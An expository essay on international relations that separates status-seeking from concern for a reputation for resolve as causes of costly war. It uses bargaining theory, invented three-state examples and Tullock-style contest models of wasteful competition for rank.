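# Status-seeking as a cause of costly conflict, and how it differs from concern for a reputation for resolve

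## What status is, and why fighting for it needs explaining

Status-seeking is the attempt to gain or keep a high position among one's peers. Scholars of international relations have long offered it as one reason why states start wars, or escalate small disputes into large ones, when the territory or money at stake is worth less than the fighting will cost. Another explanation is concern for a reputation for resolve, which leads a state to fight over something small so that future opponents will not expect it to back down. Leaders often appeal to both motives together, using words such as "honour" and "prestige".

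### The puzzle of costly war

War destroys resources, so it leaves the two sides less to divide. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) compares the stakes to a pie that fighting shrinks, so some division of the whole pie would usually have given each side more than it ends up with. A state that would probably win a disputed province in a war could take most of it by treaty, and its rival would do better to sign than to lose both the province and an army.

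*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example in which two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each player on average (half of $100, less the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In whole dollars, the first player's share can be anything from $31 to $69, with the rest going to the second. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

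The range of splits that both players prefer to war depends on each player's chance of winning. If the first player had a 70 per cent chance, war would be worth $50 to it and $10 to its rival, and both would prefer any split that gave the first player between $51 and $89. The range exists because war is costly. If war cost each player $5 instead of $20, only the splits from $46 to $54 would beat war in the even contest.

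Fearon's argument rests on three modest assumptions. The states must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share. The stakes must be divisible, or the sides must be able to make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. The argument fails for a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake, because the fight is then part of what it wants.

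So a list of things a state might gain by war does not explain the war. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from a settlement inside the range. Fearon sets aside leaders who reason badly and leaders who collect the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks the second kind matter a great deal in practice. For states that act rationally and as single units, he defends two answers. First, each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reasons to bluff, so both can be too hopeful. If each player is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Second, the sides may be able to find a good split but cannot trust each other to keep to it.

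Fearon gives less weight to the idea that some prizes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Probably nobody thought of letting the candidates alternate, but Fearon attributes that more to convention and domestic politics than to the nature of thrones. Powell argues that even when a prize is indivisible, fighting for it is still costly, so there are agreements both sides would prefer to war. In his view, the real obstacle is again that they cannot make binding promises.

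Rank has still been proposed as a reason for fighting. Thucydides gave "honor, fear, and interest" as the motives that led Athens to hold on to its empire. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) interpret his "honor" as including reputation, glory and standing, which modern scholars have had to distinguish.

### Status and its neighbours

Dafoe and colleagues define a reputation as a belief about some trait or tendency of an actor, which observers form from the actor's past behaviour. States can have reputations for repaying debts, for keeping treaties or for ruthlessness. A reputation for resolve is the belief that an actor is unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes. Backing down in a dispute outside that class may do this reputation little damage. For example, if nobody thinks the American promise to protect Japan covers the Senkaku/Diaoyu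 islands, which China also claims, the United States loses little reputation by failing to defend them.

Status is an actor's position relative to a comparison group, which the group recognises and shows through deference. Deference means giving way to another actor's wishes because of its recognised position. Standing is the more exact word for a place in a hierarchy of deference. A state has high standing when the states below it give way to its interests and everyone expects them to. An actor's comparison group, or reference group, is the set of actors it compares itself with. China, for example, is more likely to compare itself with Russia and the United States than with Belize or Yemen.

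Actors receive recognition when others treat them according to the rank they claim. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues 2019), a set of reviews of Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*, discusses a well-known case in which Germany did not receive it. In 1905 France tried to tighten its hold on North Africa without consulting Germany. Germany had no interest in acquiring Morocco, but its leaders believed they had a claim to equality with Britain and France, and they came to see the failure to consult them as a refusal of that claim.

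An actor has prestige when people share the view that others think it has some admired quality, whatever each person privately thinks. Dafoe and colleagues, crediting the game theorist Barry O'Neill, add that an actor can invest in its prestige or seize some by a bold act, whereas the community grants status. Prestige and status tend to move together in loosely organised settings, but they can separate. For example, a state keeps the status of a UN Security Council seat in good years and bad.

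Honour is the least precise of these terms. O'Neill distinguishes personal honour, which is whether someone has certain good qualities, from social honour, which is whether the group believes they have them. These qualities vary between cultures but generally include being willing to use force in defence and retaliation, keeping commitments, and caring about appearing honourable. A leader who invokes national honour may therefore mean resolve, honesty or rank.

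A theory of status most needs to distinguish status from power, because if status were only another measure of resources it would explain nothing new. The sociologist Max Weber already separated the two. Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, follow him in treating status as inequality of esteem, honour and respect, often correlated with power and wealth but with effects of its own. O'Neill defines power in terms of action. A party has the power to bring about an event if it can take some action that, done with that intention, would bring the event about. Status can have effects without any such action. Shakespeare still influences writers but has no power over them, because he can no longer act. Unlike power, status also cannot exist unnoticed by others.

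O'Neill's example from politics is Vladimir Putin's March 2018 announcement of a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The United States already had no prospect of stopping a Russian missile attack, so the weapons did not change the strategic situation. He concludes that they probably appealed to Putin for reasons of prestige and status.

Status and a reputation for resolve remain linked even when they are defined separately. Many people regard a reputation for resolve as a requirement for high standing, and high standing raises expectations about when a state ought to show resolve. Finding evidence that distinguishes the two motives is a separate task from defining them.

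### O'Neill's status scale

In his review of Renshon's book O'Neill proposes a stricter definition of status. He treats it as a scale, a set of numbers with one for each member of a group, that meets three conditions:

1. Members generally believe that those with higher numbers have more of the attributes the group values, and they believe that the others believe it too.
2. Members generally hold those with higher numbers in more esteem, and defer to them more.
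3. Members generally accept a norm that those members deserve this esteem and deference.

The valued attributes might be military holdings, democratic practice or a role in international organisations. The first condition rules out secret status, because it makes no sense for someone to claim a high status that nobody else knows about.

O'Neill tests a condition for status by looking for something that resembles status and lacks only that condition. For esteem, his example is celebrity. Celebrities form a hierarchy, since some stars are bigger than others, and everyone knows who they are and knows that everyone else knows. But celebrity does not necessarily bring esteem, and may come only from public curiosity about someone's private life. Most people would hesitate to call that status, which is a reason to include esteem in the definition.

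The example of celebrity doesn't test the third condition, a norm of deference. O'Neill defends that condition by appealing to sociology, where most definitions of status include such a norm. Ridgeway and Markus, for example, describe implicit norms that allocate status according to a person's perceived value to the group. This idea is harder to apply to states. Many governments want nuclear weapons without thinking that a state benefits the world by having them. Under O'Neill's definition, a state whose neighbours give way only out of fear has power over them but no status. His best reason for keeping the norm is that Renshon's theory depends on it. In that theory, states want the rank they *deserve*, and a claim to deserve a rank carries weight only in a group that has some idea of who ought to rank where.

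### Places, membership and distances

When one state moves from third place to second, another drops to third. Rank is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on being placed higher than others, so competition for it is mostly zero-sum.

But status can also mean membership, as in "status as a great power", and membership is easier to share. If a large group admits one more state, the existing members may lose very little. Dafoe and colleagues say that status then comes close to a club good, a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders. Existing members still lose something, because each admission slightly changes what membership means. A state can seek both rank and membership in the same war. Jack Levy and Andrew Greve read Japan's war against China in 1894–95 as a fight over rank in East Asia whose main purpose was to win recognition as a great power.

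Scholars also disagree about whether status is only an ordering or has distances between its ranks. Renshon calls it ordinal because not everyone can be high. O'Neill replies that this shows only that status is relative to a group. He also sees no reason why someone couldn't say that the first state is slightly ahead of the second and the second far ahead of the third, which a purely ordinal scale would rule out. He compares status to the hardness of minerals on the Mohs scale. A geologist in the field can observe only which stone scratches which, and so gets an ordering. In a laboratory, the depth of the scratch under standard conditions gives more than an ordering, and deference also comes in degrees.

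Renshon says that in practice researchers mostly observe which state defers to which, and that this yields ranks. But he grants that during the Cold War the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was much smaller than the gap between the Soviet Union and the third-ranked state. O'Neill has the stronger argument, and the answer matters for bargaining. If only the order counts, two states that both want first place have nothing between first and second to divide, but if distances count, the leader can concede part of its lead and still stay first.

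### The status explanation of war

With these terms in hand, the claim that states fight for status breaks down into five premises.

1. **Actors value rank apart from credibility.** They want a higher place among their peers, and would want it even if it changed nobody's estimate of whether they will back down. They may like the feeling of being esteemed, or they may want the practical benefits of deference. The premise holds in either case.
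2. **A shortfall in rank makes them readier to fight.** The shortfall is the status deficit, the gap between the rank an actor thinks it deserves and the rank others accord it. Studies usually estimate the deserved rank from material power, so a state that comes fifth in power and twelfth in recognition has a large deficit. A weak state with a low rank may have none.
3. **They expect fighting to raise their rank.** Rank consists of shared beliefs, and to change those an actor needs an event that many observers notice, each aware that the others have noticed it. A military victory over a state of higher status is the standard example.
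4. **Cheaper routes to rank are closed or do not lead far enough.** Robert Trager, another of the roundtable's reviewers, mentions aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and leading positions in international bodies as other things a state might try. A state that turns to war has found these out of reach, or expects too little from them.
5. **No settlement supplies the rank they want.** A rival can offer land, money or a seat at the conference table. For war to follow in Fearon's sense, none of the offers that the rival would prefer to a war can give the dissatisfied state the place it is after. Conceding that place might cost the rival its own, or the wider group might refuse to believe in a rank that nobody had fought for.

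## How a status motive differs from concern for a reputation for resolve

The status explanation of war assumes that actors value rank independently of credibility. If they do not, every war "for status" is really a war for a reputation for resolve, and the explanation adds nothing. Wars fought for the two reasons can look much the same, so an observer can tell the motives apart only in situations where they would lead a government to act differently.

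*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) defines resolve as the extent to which a state will risk war to get what it wants. Resolve depends on how much the state values the thing in dispute and how much it minds the losses from fighting. Opponents cannot see either directly, so they judge a state's resolve mainly by its past actions. A state with a good reputation for resolve need not fight over everything, and part of the benefit is that its opponents ask for less.

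| Question | A state that wants higher rank | A state that wants a reputation for resolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can every state have the good at once? | No, though membership of a club is easier to share | Yes, if each is resolute about its own interests |
| Whose opinion counts? | Peers, and the states that control entry to a club | Possible future opponents |
| Does the motive fade when the state expects no further disputes? | Not if it values rank for itself | Yes |
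| Does a rival's success against a third party hurt? | Yes, if it lifts the rival closer or past | No, unless the state had undertaken to protect the third party |
| Which targets attract it? | States of equal or higher rank that it can beat | States that challenge it, or whose defeat would impress likely challengers |
| Can peaceful achievements or formal recognition take the place of fighting? | Often | Rarely |

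### Where the predictions differ

Every state could have a reputation for refusing to give up its own territory, and one state's reputation would take nothing from another's. Within a single dispute, however, states can compete over who is seen as more resolved. If two states claim the same island and everyone expects both to stand firm, everyone expects a war. Dafoe and colleagues describe conflict as often a contest of expectations, in which A wins if it can convince B that A will not yield. That competition ends with the dispute, but competition for the highest status continues because two states can't each rank above the other.

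The audiences also differ. A reputation for resolve is useful with any single opponent who believes in it, even if no other state knows of it, whereas status requires wider agreement. Renshon, replying to his reviewers in Levy and colleagues, argues that A cannot have higher status than B if only a few other states think so. He adds that a few important states can start the change. If China, the United States, Russia, India and Brazil all began to treat France as ranking above Britain, other states might eventually follow. A government that tries to impress states it will never fight is therefore probably not thinking about resolve. This test is often impossible to apply, because a great power's peers are usually also its most likely opponents.

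An example shows why a reputation for resolve loses its value when no disputes remain. Suppose a state's neighbours take turns demanding money from it. If it refuses, a border clash costs it between zero and $40 million. The state knows the exact cost, while its neighbours think every amount in that range is equally likely. A neighbour gains nothing if the state refuses.

If the state pays whenever paying is cheaper than a clash, a demand of *d* million succeeds with probability (40 − *d*)/40. The neighbour's average gain is *d*(40 − *d*)/40 million, which is highest when *d* is 20, so the first neighbour demands $20 million. If the state pays, the next neighbour learns that a clash would cost the state at least $20 million, and can safely demand the same amount. If the state refuses, the next neighbour learns that a clash would cost it less than $20 million, and does best to demand only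 $10 million.

Suppose a clash would actually cost a state $25 million. If it faces two demands, paying both costs $40 million. Fighting over the first and paying the second costs $35 million ($25 million plus $10 million), provided the second neighbour doesn't suspect a bluff. If it faces only one demand, fighting costs $25 million and paying costs $20 million, so it should pay. The state therefore has reason to fight only if it expects a second demand. The formal models that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe have this structure. The challenger weighs a bigger gain against a bigger risk of refusal, and later challengers infer from the defender's answer which part of the range the defender belongs to.

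Some evidence suggests that governments behave this way. Dafoe and colleagues report Barbara Walter's finding that governments have more reason to build a reputation for resisting separatists when many other groups might make valuable claims later. They also report Todd Sechser's finding that states were more likely to resist threats from challengers that were nearby, were powerful or had a record of aggression, and so were likely to threaten them again. Walter's finding is better evidence of concern for a reputation for resolve. A concern for rank could also explain Sechser's, because a powerful neighbour is the sort of state with which a government compares itself.

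Some scholars doubt that observers draw lessons from a state's past behaviour at all. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo disagree, and find that states' past actions are closely connected to whether they face new disputes. Even if fighting for a reputation doesn't work, a leader who expects it to work still has the motive.

The two motives are easier to tell apart when a rival succeeds against somebody else. If two states compete for first place in a region and one defeats a third, the other loses status. Its reputation for resolve doesn't change, because nobody has learned whether it would back down in a dispute of its own. This doesn't hold if the state had promised to protect the loser, since standing aside would then count as backing down. The victory may also make the rival bolder or stronger, which is a good reason for the state to worry about its security but doesn't affect its own reputation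 for resolve.

The choice of target is also evidence of a state's motive, though weaker evidence than it might seem. A state seeking rank gains little by beating a state that everyone already places below it. Renshon expects a dissatisfied state to choose an opponent that is weaker than itself but has similar or higher status, such as an old power whose army has decayed. In Levy and colleagues, Trager objects that defeating a weak state will surprise observers only if they predict the outcome of wars from rank rather than strength. If they look at strength, they will have expected the victory and have no reason to revise the ranking.

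Attacking a bystander is weaker evidence of a status motive. According to a review of Joslyn Barnhart's work published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, humiliated states prefer to take revenge on whoever humiliated them, but when they are too weak for that, they assert their status at the expense of third parties. Concern for a reputation for resolve can also lead a state to use force against a third party. In 1975, after the American defeat in Vietnam, Cambodia seized the US container ship *Mayaguez*. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite the Ford administration's aggressive response as an attempt to show resolve after Vietnam. The target's rank is therefore more informative than whether it was a bystander. In this case, rank points away from a status motive, because defeating Cambodia could not have raised the United States in any hierarchy.

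Governments can best tell the two motives apart by offering a substitute and seeing how the state responds. The introduction to Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) describes the Potsdam conference of 1945, where Truman, Churchill and Stalin could not agree on who should enter the room first, so they came in simultaneously through three separate doors. That solution worked because the dispute was about precedence. Renshon also mentions the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who urged the United States to offer "status bribes", meaning recognition in return for better behaviour. Such recognition does little for a reputation for resolve, because an opponent learns very little from a state's seat on a committee about whether it will fight for an island. The exception is a seat that peers granted under threat of war, which is evidence of the state's resolve as well as its rank.

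### Why publicity does not separate the motives

Both motives give a government reason to act in public, so insisting on an audience doesn't show that it is after status. Only a public event can change a government's rank, and Renshon adds that the event must also be dramatic and unambiguous. But a refusal to back down also does nothing to discourage future opponents if nobody hears about it.

The two motives differ in degree, because status requires people to know that others know about an act, whereas a reputation with one opponent requires only that this opponent was watching. Dafoe and colleagues, following O'Neill, argue that a humiliation does much less damage when each witness is unaware that there were others. A state that quietly demonstrated its firmness to one likely enemy after another, and did not mind that nobody else knew, would be showing concern for a reputation for resolve.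 Such cases must be rare, because one public act reaches all the likely enemies at once.

### A crisis in which the motives lead to different actions

Arden, Boren and Corda are three invented states on the same sea. Arden has long been the leading naval power. Boren's fleet captures an islet from Corda, and other states in the region start treating Boren as the leading power instead. Arden never promised to protect Corda. The islet is worth nothing to Arden, which has settled its own differences with Boren and expects no challenge from anyone else. Arden's navy could drive Boren from the islet at a cost of $10 billion, which would give Arden an 80 per cent chance of regaining first place.

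If Arden's government cares only about its reputation for resolve, it won't send the fleet, because the expedition would cost $10 billion and there are no future opponents to persuade. If the government cares about rank and would pay up to $15 billion to be first, the expedition is worth $12 billion to it on average (80 per cent of $15 billion). It therefore sends the fleet, for an average gain of $2 billion after costs.

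Now suppose the other states offer Arden the permanent chair of a new maritime council, and everyone, including Boren, would recognize the chair as a sign of first place. The government that wants rank values the chair at the full $15 billion and gets it at no cost, so it cancels the expedition and leaves Boren with the islet. The government that wants a reputation for resolve would not have sailed even without the offer. If a historian found that Arden had prepared its fleet but stood down when offered the chair, that would be good evidence of a status motive.

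The example depends mostly on the assumption that Arden expects no more disputes. Real governments can nearly always name a future opponent, so they can usually give a reputation for resolve as a reason.

### Status for its own sake and status for influence

Leaders or citizens can value rank intrinsically, as an end in itself, or instrumentally, for what it brings. Renshon thinks both matter, since high status feels good and also brings security, wealth and influence.

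Instrumental status is much harder to distinguish from a reputation for resolve, because a state that pursues either is trying to influence how others will treat it later. Barnhart, in *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, argues that states often acquire territory or weapons to persuade others that they should be listened to, rather than for security. But a state that never backs down also gets others to listen. And a government that wants rank only for the influence it brings would stop making sacrifices for it once it expected no further dealings with its peers, just as it would stop making sacrifices for a reputation for resolve.

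Two differences remain. First, influence matters outside disputes, so a state that expects years of peace may still want a say over trade rules or over who runs an international body. During such a period, its desire for a reputation for resolve should fall faster than its desire for rank. Second, a rival's rise still hurts the state, because other governments will start consulting the rival first.

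It is difficult to prove that a state wanted status for its own sake, and Dafoe and colleagues reject several kinds of evidence that researchers have offered. A state that gives up money or safety for status may expect to get more back later. A disastrous result does not show that the decision was irrational, because leaders decide using the information they have at the time. Strong emotion is not proof either, because enemies have more reason not to attack a leader who they know will retaliate out of wounded honour even when retaliation is pointless. For example, starting a nuclear war in response to a Soviet attack on Europe would have been suicidal for the United States, but the prospect of it could still have deterred the attack.

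They conclude that the debate over intrinsic and instrumental motives is largely futile. That goes a little too far as theory, because the two motives predict different behaviour when a state has no future dealings to think about. But states are hardly ever in that position, so the conclusion seems right about what historians can establish.

### Is status only an expectation of firmness?

The most serious objection to the distinction is that status reduces to a reputation for resolve. The argument is that low-ranked states defer to high-ranked ones because they expect them to stand firm in a clash, and that high-ranked states know this and do stand firm. On this view, a hierarchy is just a set of shared expectations about who will yield to whom, and a state that wants a higher place in it wants others to expect that it will not yield.

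Part of this objection is true. Dafoe and colleagues accept that contests of expectations *sometimes* produce a hierarchy, in which everyone expects the states at the top to hold out against those below. Renshon describes status as a resource for coordinating expectations of dominance and deference, which is very close to the objector's view. The objection can also explain why a rival's victory hurts. If Boren's success makes everyone expect Arden to yield to Boren, then Arden has lost some of its reputation for resolve after all. But this reply stretches the idea of a reputation, because observers would have to draw Arden's reputation from its own conduct, which has not changed.

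One answer to the objection is that people can think an actor deserves deference. O'Neill uses a separate word, "face", for a group's common expectation of who will defer to whom. He explains in Levy and colleagues that face, unlike status, doesn't need admired traits to justify the pattern. The objection describes face well, but status adds a belief that the high-ranked members have earned their place, and this belief changes behaviour. People may defer because they accept the norm, or because they care what the rest of the group will think of them if they don't, and neither reason requires them to expect a fight. Renshon notes that high-status individuals get better economic treatment from those below them, and this hardly depends on a willingness to fight.

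This reply works only where such a norm exists. Among states that give way purely out of fear, status is nothing more than expectations about who will stand firm against whom. An objector could fairly say that most of international politics is like that, but some of it is not. Levy points out that certain hierarchies, such as those based on environmental or humanitarian work, have nothing to do with power, and it would be odd to say that states rise in them by refusing to back down.

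A permanent seat on the UN Security Council gives a state institutional rank that does not change with its recent behaviour, whereas its reputation for resolve is supposed to change. When Argentina's military government decided to invade the Falkland Islands, a British colony, in 1982, it was confident that Britain would not fight. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo trace that confidence to earlier colonial disputes in which Britain had given way, including Suez in 1956 and Rhodesia. Britain therefore had a reputation for irresolution, at least over colonies, yet it kept its permanent seat throughout those years. This shows that rank is not the same thing as an expectation that a state will stand firm.

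States may want a permanent seat on the UN Security Council for its veto rather than its rank. But a veto is not a reputation for resolve either, so this doesn't show that the status motive is just concern for such a reputation. That claim therefore holds for loosely organised hierarchies settled by force, but fails where norms or institutions maintain the order. Since states live under both kinds of hierarchy, a researcher has to ask which kind was at stake in a particular war.

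### Where the motives coincide

A government may defend its reputation for resolve to keep its status, even where the two are distinct, because its peers often treat that reputation as a condition of high standing. When a high-ranked state gives way to a low-ranked one, Dafoe and colleagues expect more damage to both its status and its reputation than if the ranks were reversed, because the outcome is more surprising. Honour depends on other qualities besides resolve. In many cultures a person can lose it through cowardice, dishonesty or disobedience, and a failure in one respect makes others think worse of the person in every respect.

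Leaders' own words seldom show whether they wanted status or a reputation for resolve, since they use "honour", "prestige" and "credibility" almost interchangeably. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote President Truman as saying that failing to respond in Korea would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". His stated reason was resolve, because he was concerned with how future aggressors would react. But they also note that leaders can appeal to reputation to win public support, so a stated reason may not be the real one. General Matthew Ridgway complained in a letter that official policy in Korea was "particularly debilitating to our prestige". Renshon quotes this as evidence of concern for status, but a general worried about what the enemy would try next could have written the same thing.

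Sometimes neither interpretation is quite right. In 1952 British officials argued against giving up the Falklands because a public admission that Britain was unable to keep them would mean a "loss of prestige wholly out of proportion to the saving in money". Renshon treats this, too, as concern for status, but the officials feared an admission of *inability*, which bears on a reputation for strength at least as much as on rank or resolve. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review article, argues that scholars have concentrated on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation. This neglect makes it easy to classify such remarks as concern for either status or resolve, when there should be more categories.

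In Levy and colleagues, Levy warns against treating such statements as conclusive. He gives the example of a remark by the Russian foreign minister in July 1914, which Renshon takes to be mostly about status. Levy, writing with William Mulligan, takes it to be about resolve and the balance of power. He advises interpreting the words in a wider context. The most useful context is a choice the government made that only one of the motives could explain.

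In another version of the invented sea example, Arden is still the leading power and expects many more quarrels over fishing. Corda, the weakest of the three states, seizes a fishing boat from Arden and demands that Arden's fleet keep away from its coast. A government worried about its reputation for resolve would refuse, because Boren and others with claims of their own would learn that Arden backs down under pressure. A government worried about rank would also refuse, because yielding in public to the lowest-ranked state would invert the ranking. Both governments would send a warship and speak of the nation's honour.

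Corda could still find out which kind of government it faced. It might offer to release the boat and salute Arden's flag in front of the whole region if Arden secretly agreed to fish elsewhere. A government that cared only about rank could accept, provided it trusted Corda to keep the secret. A government that cared about resolve would hesitate even if it trusted Corda, because Corda itself would have learned that seizing a boat works.

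## Why competition for rank wastes resources

If two rival navies have ten battleships each and both governments build twenty more, the navies are still equal in rank, but each country has paid for twenty ships. Governments that wanted the ships only for rank have gained nothing. Economists have studied this kind of loss among consumers, lobbyists and employees, and have modeled how much rivals will spend on rank and when they will spend more than the material prize is worth.

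### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. He never defined it exactly, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes, leadership jobs and status symbols. Economic growth can provide every family with a refrigerator, but not with a house on an uncrowded shore.

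Demand for such a good may crowd it, as when a new suburb cuts an older one off from the countryside. It may also push up the price until only the richest can buy. Hirsch compared the competition for leadership jobs to an obstacle course that keeps getting longer, because more people seek the same posts and so spend more years in education to get them. As a group, the applicants gain nothing from the extra years except what they learn. The title of an essay on Hirsch's book, Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), describes the same effect.

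The economist Robert Frank calls goods positional when their value depends heavily on comparison with what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he illustrates this with two choices. Most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also take four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than holidays, and people who compete over houses work too much and rest too little.

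Frank compares competition for rank to an arms race. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but a country with fewer weapons may lose its independence. Both therefore move money from consumption to weapons, and neither becomes safer. If falling behind in consumption hurt just as much, neither country would gain by switching, and there would be no race.

High status is a positional good in both senses, but a wasteful race doesn't show that the competitors want status. The two countries in Frank's example compete because they fear conquest. Tyssedal points out that competition over goods in fixed supply can be wasteful even if nobody cares how they compare with others. For example, two states may race to occupy the only deep harbour on a coast simply because they want a harbour.

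Kashdan and Klein call several of Frank's assumptions shaky, including that leisure and government activities are much less positional than the goods he wants to tax. This is a strong objection to a tax on large houses, since it is hard to measure how positional each good is. It is a weaker objection to the claim about rank itself, because only one state can rank first, however much states spend.

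### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of how much competitors will spend. Players spend money to compete for a prize, and losers don't get their money back. Each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total spending, as if every dollar bought a lottery ticket.

Suppose the prize is worth *V* to each of *n* players. A player who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* has an average gain of

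*V* · *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar of spending raises the player's expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)². The player stops when an extra dollar brings in only a dollar, so *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Identical players all spend the same amount, which makes *Y* equal to (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this gives *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1, and therefore

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

With a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Ten players spend only 9 each, but 90 in total. The share of the prize's value that the players spend in total is called rent dissipation, and here it is (*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* players. "Rent" means a gain from capturing existing wealth, such as the profit from a monopoly licence.

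If neither player spent anything, each would still have an even chance of winning, and together they would save 50. But such an agreement is hard to keep, because either player can gain by breaking it. Suppose they agree to spend 5 each, which leaves each with an average gain of 45. A player who secretly spends 17 instead raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 77 per cent, and its average gain to about 60.

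How much competitors waste also depends on how much a small advantage in spending improves the odds of winning. Economists represent this by raising each player's spending to a power, τ, before calculating its share of the total, which is its chance of winning. If one player spends twice as much as its only rival, it wins two times in three when τ is 1 and four times in five when τ is 2. A formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a paper on contest design, implies that two players competing for a prize worth *V* each spend τ*V*/4 when τ is below 2. If the prize is worth 100 and τ is 1.5, each spends 37.5. Once τ reaches 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize on average.

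Other economists have expected full waste for a different reason. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes Richard Posner's claim that competitors together spend exactly what the prize is worth, because any remaining profit attracts new entrants. This argument applies better to lobbying than to rivalry between great powers, since few states can compete for first place.

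Competitors in a long rivalry may waste less than the prize is worth. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that when a contest consists of a series of battles and can end after a limited number of them, the competitors' total spending is always less, on average, than the value of the prize. The paper connects this with discouragement, which leads competitors in a weak position to spend less. The upper limit on waste is lower for a best-of-three contest than for a best-of-seven.

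None of this explains why rivals would together spend more than the prize is worth. If two rivals spend a total of 120 on a prize of 100, at least one of them is spending more than it can expect to win and would do better to stay out. Unless that rival has made a mistake, it must care about something besides the prize.

### Adding rivalry and a status prize

In *Behavior in Contests*, Sheremeta (2014) describes two additions to Tullock's model that could explain such spending. Players may care how their gains compare with other people's, or they may value winning for its own sake.

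The relative-payoff weight, θ, is how much a player values a unit of loss to its rival compared with a unit of gain to itself. At θ = 0 the player is indifferent to its rival's payoff, and at θ = 1 it cares only about the difference between their payoffs.

For two players who spend *x* and *y*, the first player now wants to maximise its own average gain minus θ times the rival's:

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x* − θ[*V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*) − *y*].

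A higher chance for the first player means a lower chance for the rival, so each percentage point is worth 1 + θ times as much as before. The condition for stopping becomes *V*(1 + θ)*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Setting *x* equal to *y* gives

*x* = *V*(1 + θ)/4.

With a prize of 100, each player spends 25 when θ is 0, 37.5 when it is 0.5 and 50 when it is 1. Two players who care only about relative position thus spend the whole prize between them and on average gain nothing. Neither can improve its position by dropping out, because the other would then win 100 after spending 50 and finish 50 ahead.

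This kind of rivalry raises total spending most when there are few competitors. If each of *n* players compares itself with the average of the others, the same steps show that each spends *V*(*n* − 1 + θ)/*n*². As θ rises from 0 to 1, total spending doubles from 50 to 100 with two players, but rises only from 90 to 100 with ten.

The value of winning for its own sake is simpler to add. Suppose that winning brings a separate status prize, *S*, which is how much more a player values being recognised as the winner than as the loser. The player acts as though the whole prize were *V* + *S*, so with two players who are indifferent to each other's gains

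*x* = (*V* + *S*)/4.

Together the two states spend (*V* + *S*)/2, which exceeds the material prize *V* whenever the rank is worth more to them (*S* > *V*). For example, if a province is worth 100 and the rank that comes with it is worth 200, each state spends 75 and gains, on average, only 50 worth of territory. The spending is still rational because each state also values the rank, so an even chance of winning both is worth 150 to it.

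A state that does not care about rank can still lose from this competition. Suppose only one of two states places the extra 200 of value on victory. In Tullock's model, each state's spending is proportional to the value it places on winning. The status-seeker spends 56.25 and wins three times in four, while its rival spends 18.75 and gains 6.25 on average. The rival would have gained 25 on average if neither state valued rank. Their joint spending is 75, half of what it would be if both wanted the rank.

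These results show that a status motive can produce spending above the material stakes, but high spending alone isn't enough to infer that motive. For example, each of two players spends 50 on a prize of 100 if θ is 1, if *S* is 100, or if both care only about the material prize and small advantages are decisive enough (τ = 2). Participants in laboratory contests often spend more than Tullock's model predicts, but Sheremeta also lists mistakes and biased judgement as possible reasons.

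A researcher could also choose *S* to fit the result. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, report the economist Andrew Postlewaite's objection that putting status directly into people's preferences lets one explain anything by adjusting those preferences at will. The objection is a good one, because saying that a state valued rank at 200 explains nothing if the historian's only evidence is how much the state spent. The status prize needs separate evidence, such as spending on contests with no material prize. In the model, players who want to win for its own sake still spend *S*/4 when *V* is zero, while players who care only about relative material gains spend nothing.

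### The size of a lead and the order of finish

The weight θ and the prize *S* also represent different ideas of rank, since a player with a high θ cares how far ahead it is, while one who wants *S* cares only about who wins.

Suppose one navy has 30 ships, and its rival has 20 and can build only five more. The larger navy can stop building if it cares only about ranking first, but if it cares about the size of its lead, it still has a reason to build another ship. It would also have a reason to lose one ship in order to sink two of the rival's, because its lead would grow from 10 to 11, whereas a navy that cared only about rank would gain nothing from that exchange.

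If two rival navies have 25 ships each, one more ship decides which ranks first, and an admiralty that wants first place may pay almost anything for it. An admiralty that values each ship of lead equally would value that ship no more than any other. Concern for rank alone should therefore produce intense competition between close rivals and little between distant ones, while concern for the size of the lead can keep a race going long after everyone knows who is first.

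### When the effort is useful

Competition for rank is not always wasteful. In a rank-order tournament, a worker's pay depends on his rank among his colleagues rather than on how much he produces. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) shows that such a scheme can lead workers to put in the efficient amount of effort.

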